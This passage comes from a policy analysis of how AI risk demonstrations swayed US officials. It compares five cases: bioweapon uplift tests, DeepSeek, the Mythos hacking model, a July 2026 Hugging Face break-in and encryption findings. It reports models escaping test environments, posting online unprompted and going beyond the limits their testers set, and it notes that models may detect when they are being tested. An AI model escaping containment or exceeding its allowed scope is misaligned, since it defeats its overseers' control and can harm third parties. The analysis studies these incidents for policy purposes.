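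The researchers returned for a larger event on 1 September. Pedro Allende, a Homeland Security under secretary, said that "seeing is believing" and that typing in a question oneself was irreplaceable (NCITE, 2026). The members' surprise seems real, but nobody compared them with colleagues who had only read a briefing. The members also had no easy way to judge whether the plans would work, or whether a search engine would have given them much the same information.

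The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025) describes an exhibition in a House office building in February 2025. Three months later, the House voted to stop states from enforcing almost any rule on AI. The exhibition may have changed some members' minds, but not enough to defeat that measure.

### The biological briefings of 2023

In 2023 Anthropic asked Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity company, to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone make a biological weapon. Rocco Casagrande, the company's executive chair, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, described the tests in *Written Statement* (Casagrande, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December. His staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a weapon, and asked each at least ten times because a model's answers vary. The models often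 made mistakes, but could answer almost every question correctly at least some of the time. Earlier versions did significantly worse, so Casagrande expected the next generation to be more dangerous.

These tests measured what the models knew, but not how much help they would give beyond a library or a search engine. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, worked with Gryphon on a small trial to measure this. Teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a leading AI model and others with only the internet. Those with the model produced significantly better operational plans, but the scientific parts of their plans were not significantly different. Casagrande called the result preliminary and said the lack of a large enough comparison was a major shortcoming.

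Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande bringing a small black box to brief White House officials. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators that AI could enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks within two to three years. According to Fox News, he said all the officials his company had briefed "found the results disquieting".

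Biden signed his AI order that October. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that the order dealt with biological weapons in several sections and included provisions on DNA synthesis. The briefings may help explain why the order paid so much attention to biology. They can't have been the only cause of the order, because the White House was already preparing to meet the heads of four AI companies in early May, according to its *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023).

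After Trump returned to office and revoked the order, the White House's team of biosecurity specialists shrank until, at times, nobody there worked only on biosecurity, according to former officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AI models had become more capable in the meantime, so weaker evidence does not explain the change. The White House showed some renewed attention to the danger in July 2026, when it said it would convene agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

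### How DeepSeek strengthened the case for speed

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. Anyone could download it, and American engineers soon confirmed that it came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, since China would not have put similar limits on its own companies.

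Trump had revoked that order on the day R1 came out, and he signed his own order against Biden's remaining AI policies four days before Nvidia's fall. DeepSeek therefore wasn't why he began deregulating, but it gave officials a vivid reason to continue, because a rival that seemed so close made caution look riskier.

Others who were equally worried about China drew a different conclusion. Within days of the fall in Nvidia's stock, Senator Josh Hawley proposed cutting off trade and cooperation with China on AI.

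### Five cases compared

| | Biological briefings, 2023 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Mythos, April 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Encryption, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it showed | Chatbots could supply useful knowledge for a biological weapon | A Chinese company was close behind the American leaders | AI could find and exploit unknown software flaws | A model could escape a test and attack another company | AI could find weaknesses in some internet encryption |
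| Who could check | Developers and specialist testers | Anyone could test the model, though not its claimed cost | Selected companies, the NSA and British testers | OpenAI and Hugging Face, from their records | The companies and government specialists |
| Harm named | A deliberate pandemic | Loss of America's lead | Attacks on banks and utilities | A break-in by a model its maker failed to contain | Theft of protected information |
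| Office responsible | White House biosecurity staff and several agencies | No single office | Treasury for banks; the cyber director for coordination | No obvious one | The NSA for national security systems; NIST for civilian standards |
| Remedy at hand | Model testing and screening of DNA orders | Fewer rules at home or tighter chip controls | Software repairs and early access for defenders | Better containment and incident reporting, with no agreed regulator | New encryption standards |
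| Action taken | Biden's executive order | Trump kept to the deregulation he had begun | A meeting with bank chiefs, then a voluntary testing order | Letters to OpenAI, an FTC investigation and a voluntary accord | Reported limits on research, then a public warning |
| Delay | About three months from Amodei's testimony | None, because the policy had already changed | Same day for the banks; eight weeks for the order | Days for the letters; about two months for the accord | Months from the first private reports |

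Some of these responses had other causes as well. The September accord, for example, also followed public warnings from the heads of AI companies.

Officials seem more likely to act when they or people they trust can check a demonstration. The NSA could examine both Mythos and the encryption findings. But such checking doesn't seem necessary, because Biden acted in 2023 when the best controlled trial was small and had mixed results. Good evidence isn't enough either, since Trump's September posts did not address the Hugging Face attack even though OpenAI itself had disclosed it.

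A demonstration also seems more likely to change minds when there is a specific victim and an office responsible for the problem. Treasury was responsible for the banks that Mythos threatened, while no office was responsible for escaped models. DeepSeek is the exception, since it quickly affected thinking across the administration although no single office was responsible for keeping America's lead.

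The encryption case suggests that a ready remedy matters, because NIST had already approved replacement methods. But having a proposal ready achieved little after the Hugging Face attack. In the week news of the attack came out, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required companies to report such incidents. The people who controlled the agenda did not want to take it up, and the House did not vote on it.

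Actual damage seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Hugging Face was the only one of the five cases in which an AI attack had a real victim. The attack prompted investigators to act, but it did not persuade the president that AI might escape human control.

The condition that best fits all five cases is that whoever has to approve the proposed remedy must find it acceptable. Trump signed the June testing order only after aides had reduced its demands on the industry, whereas Biden had been willing to require reports from developers. This condition is circular if the only evidence that a remedy was acceptable is that the president accepted it, so his earlier statements are a better test. Trump had long opposed slowing American companies, so one could have predicted that he would reject Amodei's request for a slower pace in September.

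The June export controls on Anthropic, which are not among the five cases, fit this explanation less well. They were expensive for an American company, and the demonstration behind them was weak. Trump may have accepted the cost because he disliked Anthropic, but an explanation adjusted in this way after the fact can fit almost any outcome.

### Could something else explain the changes?

Changes of staff and president explain the retreat on biological risk better than any new evidence does, and the officials who succeeded Sacks were more willing to act on Mythos. These changes explain less about encryption. The reported limits on research began while Susie Wiles and Sean Cairncross were still in office, and the NSA issued its warning after both had left.

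Lobbying explains the content of the remedies better than their timing. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to enlarge or contain an issue after a focusing event. Technology companies and their allies helped shorten the testing period in the June order, but they had already opposed burdensome rules before Mythos. The administration lobbied too. In April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios reported that officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills, according to Platformer. The officials had apparently become more worried about hacking while still opposing state regulation.

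The dispute over the Pentagon's contract is another possible cause of the stricter policy in June. Klare argues that officials wanted to prevent other suppliers from limiting how the government used AI. This motive explains the contract rules in that month's national security memorandum, but not the clearinghouse for software flaws.

Public opinion can't easily explain the fastest decisions. Bessent met the bank chiefs on the day the public learned about Mythos, and officials were restraining encryption research before the public knew of the problem. Voters may have had more influence on Congress and on September's pre-election accord.

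The companies also have an interest in impressing officials. Anthropic commissioned the 2023 tests, built Mythos and supplied some of the encryption findings. That interest is a good reason to demand independent tests, as British officials did with Mythos, but it doesn't explain which demonstrations succeed. DeepSeek had no obvious interest in persuading Washington to deregulate. OpenAI had reason to be embarrassed by the July escape. Embarrassment normally makes an admission more credible, although an escape can also advertise a model's power.

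### Why one event can strengthen opposite beliefs

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people won't experience an event as a warning unless they understand beforehand what it would mean. A commenter on the essay quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's remark that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see a warning in an event that another sees as a minor bug that engineers can easily fix.

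Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how reasonable people can see the same incident and still disagree widely. It multiplies a person's earlier odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose two officials both think an escape is ten times as likely if advanced AI is inherently hard to control. An official who was 50 percent sure that AI is hard to control should now be about 91 percent sure, while one who was 1 percent sure should now be about 9 percent sure. A third official who thinks careless engineering would make an escape equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of one, so the incident should not change that official's belief.

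People may also agree that the danger has grown but recommend opposite policies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of an AI race, concludes that a warning shot could accelerate the race. For example, suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and American officials put its probability at 10 percent if the United States builds the most powerful AI first and 20 percent if China does. Building it first reduces the expected harm from 20 units to 10. If an accident then convinces them that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, building it first reduces the expected harm by 100 units instead of 10, so they have more reason to hurry. If they think a catastrophe is equally likely whichever country is first, its size doesn't affect which country they want to win.

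The Hugging Face attack should have weakened this argument for speed because the AI that escaped was American. An official who responded by raising their estimate of the American probability of failure from 10 to 20 percent would no longer have a safety reason to want the United States to win, though they might still have military and economic reasons. The model's conclusion also depends on rivals being unable to slow down together. Under the model, a severe enough shock might still lead governments to impose outside rules, such as liability, that change the companies' incentives.

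Officials could reduce some of this disagreement by deciding in advance which events would change their minds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) presents a framework for tracking signs of loss of control and reporting them to policymakers. Using such a framework would make it harder for officials to reinterpret an incident to suit their existing position, though they could still disagree about the remedy.

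### Why a hacking test says little about loss of control

A single success in a hacking test proves that a model can break into a system. Loss of control, however, depends partly on what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack, or when people tell it to stop. Tests can't prove that a model will always obey, however many it passes, especially if it can tell when it is being tested.

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model, it published both hacking results and an account of an escape. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the company's 244-page technical document described the model breaking out of a test environment and then posting on public web pages without being told to. Officials responded strongly to the hacking results, but there is little sign that the escape influenced them. Both disclosures came from the same company on the same date and concerned the same model,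 so none of these factors can explain the different responses. The escape had no obvious victim, and no department had to deal with it. Officials may also have missed it in such a long document.

Even the July attack was ambiguous as a demonstration of loss of control. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability, so people had told it to attack something, but it went far outside the limits they had set. Officials could see either a model defying its makers or a hacking tool in a badly secured test. The second interpretation would be harder to defend if a model escaped during ordinary office work.

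### What five cases cannot settle

Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of these. The cases also influenced one another. By the time the companies reported their encryption results, officials had spent months dealing with Mythos and may have been more willing to believe any warning from the same laboratories.

These cases are also well known, which makes demonstrations look more influential than they usually are. A fair sample would include the Mexican break-ins, the February 2025 exhibition, and private briefings that officials heard and forgot. The measured delays also depend on the starting date. Biden's order came eight months after Gryphon began testing models in February 2023, but three months after Amodei's testimony.

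Official action is an imperfect sign of changed beliefs. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from it, because some laws just send more money to existing programmes. Officials' beliefs can also change without leading to official action. The new models alarmed Vance, for example, but he remained suspicious of regulation.

Sessions like NCITE's could provide better evidence. A committee could ask its members what they believe and which policies they would support, then randomly choose who tries the models first and who starts with a written briefing. Comparing the two groups' answers and votes over the following months would show whether using a dangerous model affects legislators beyond their first reaction.
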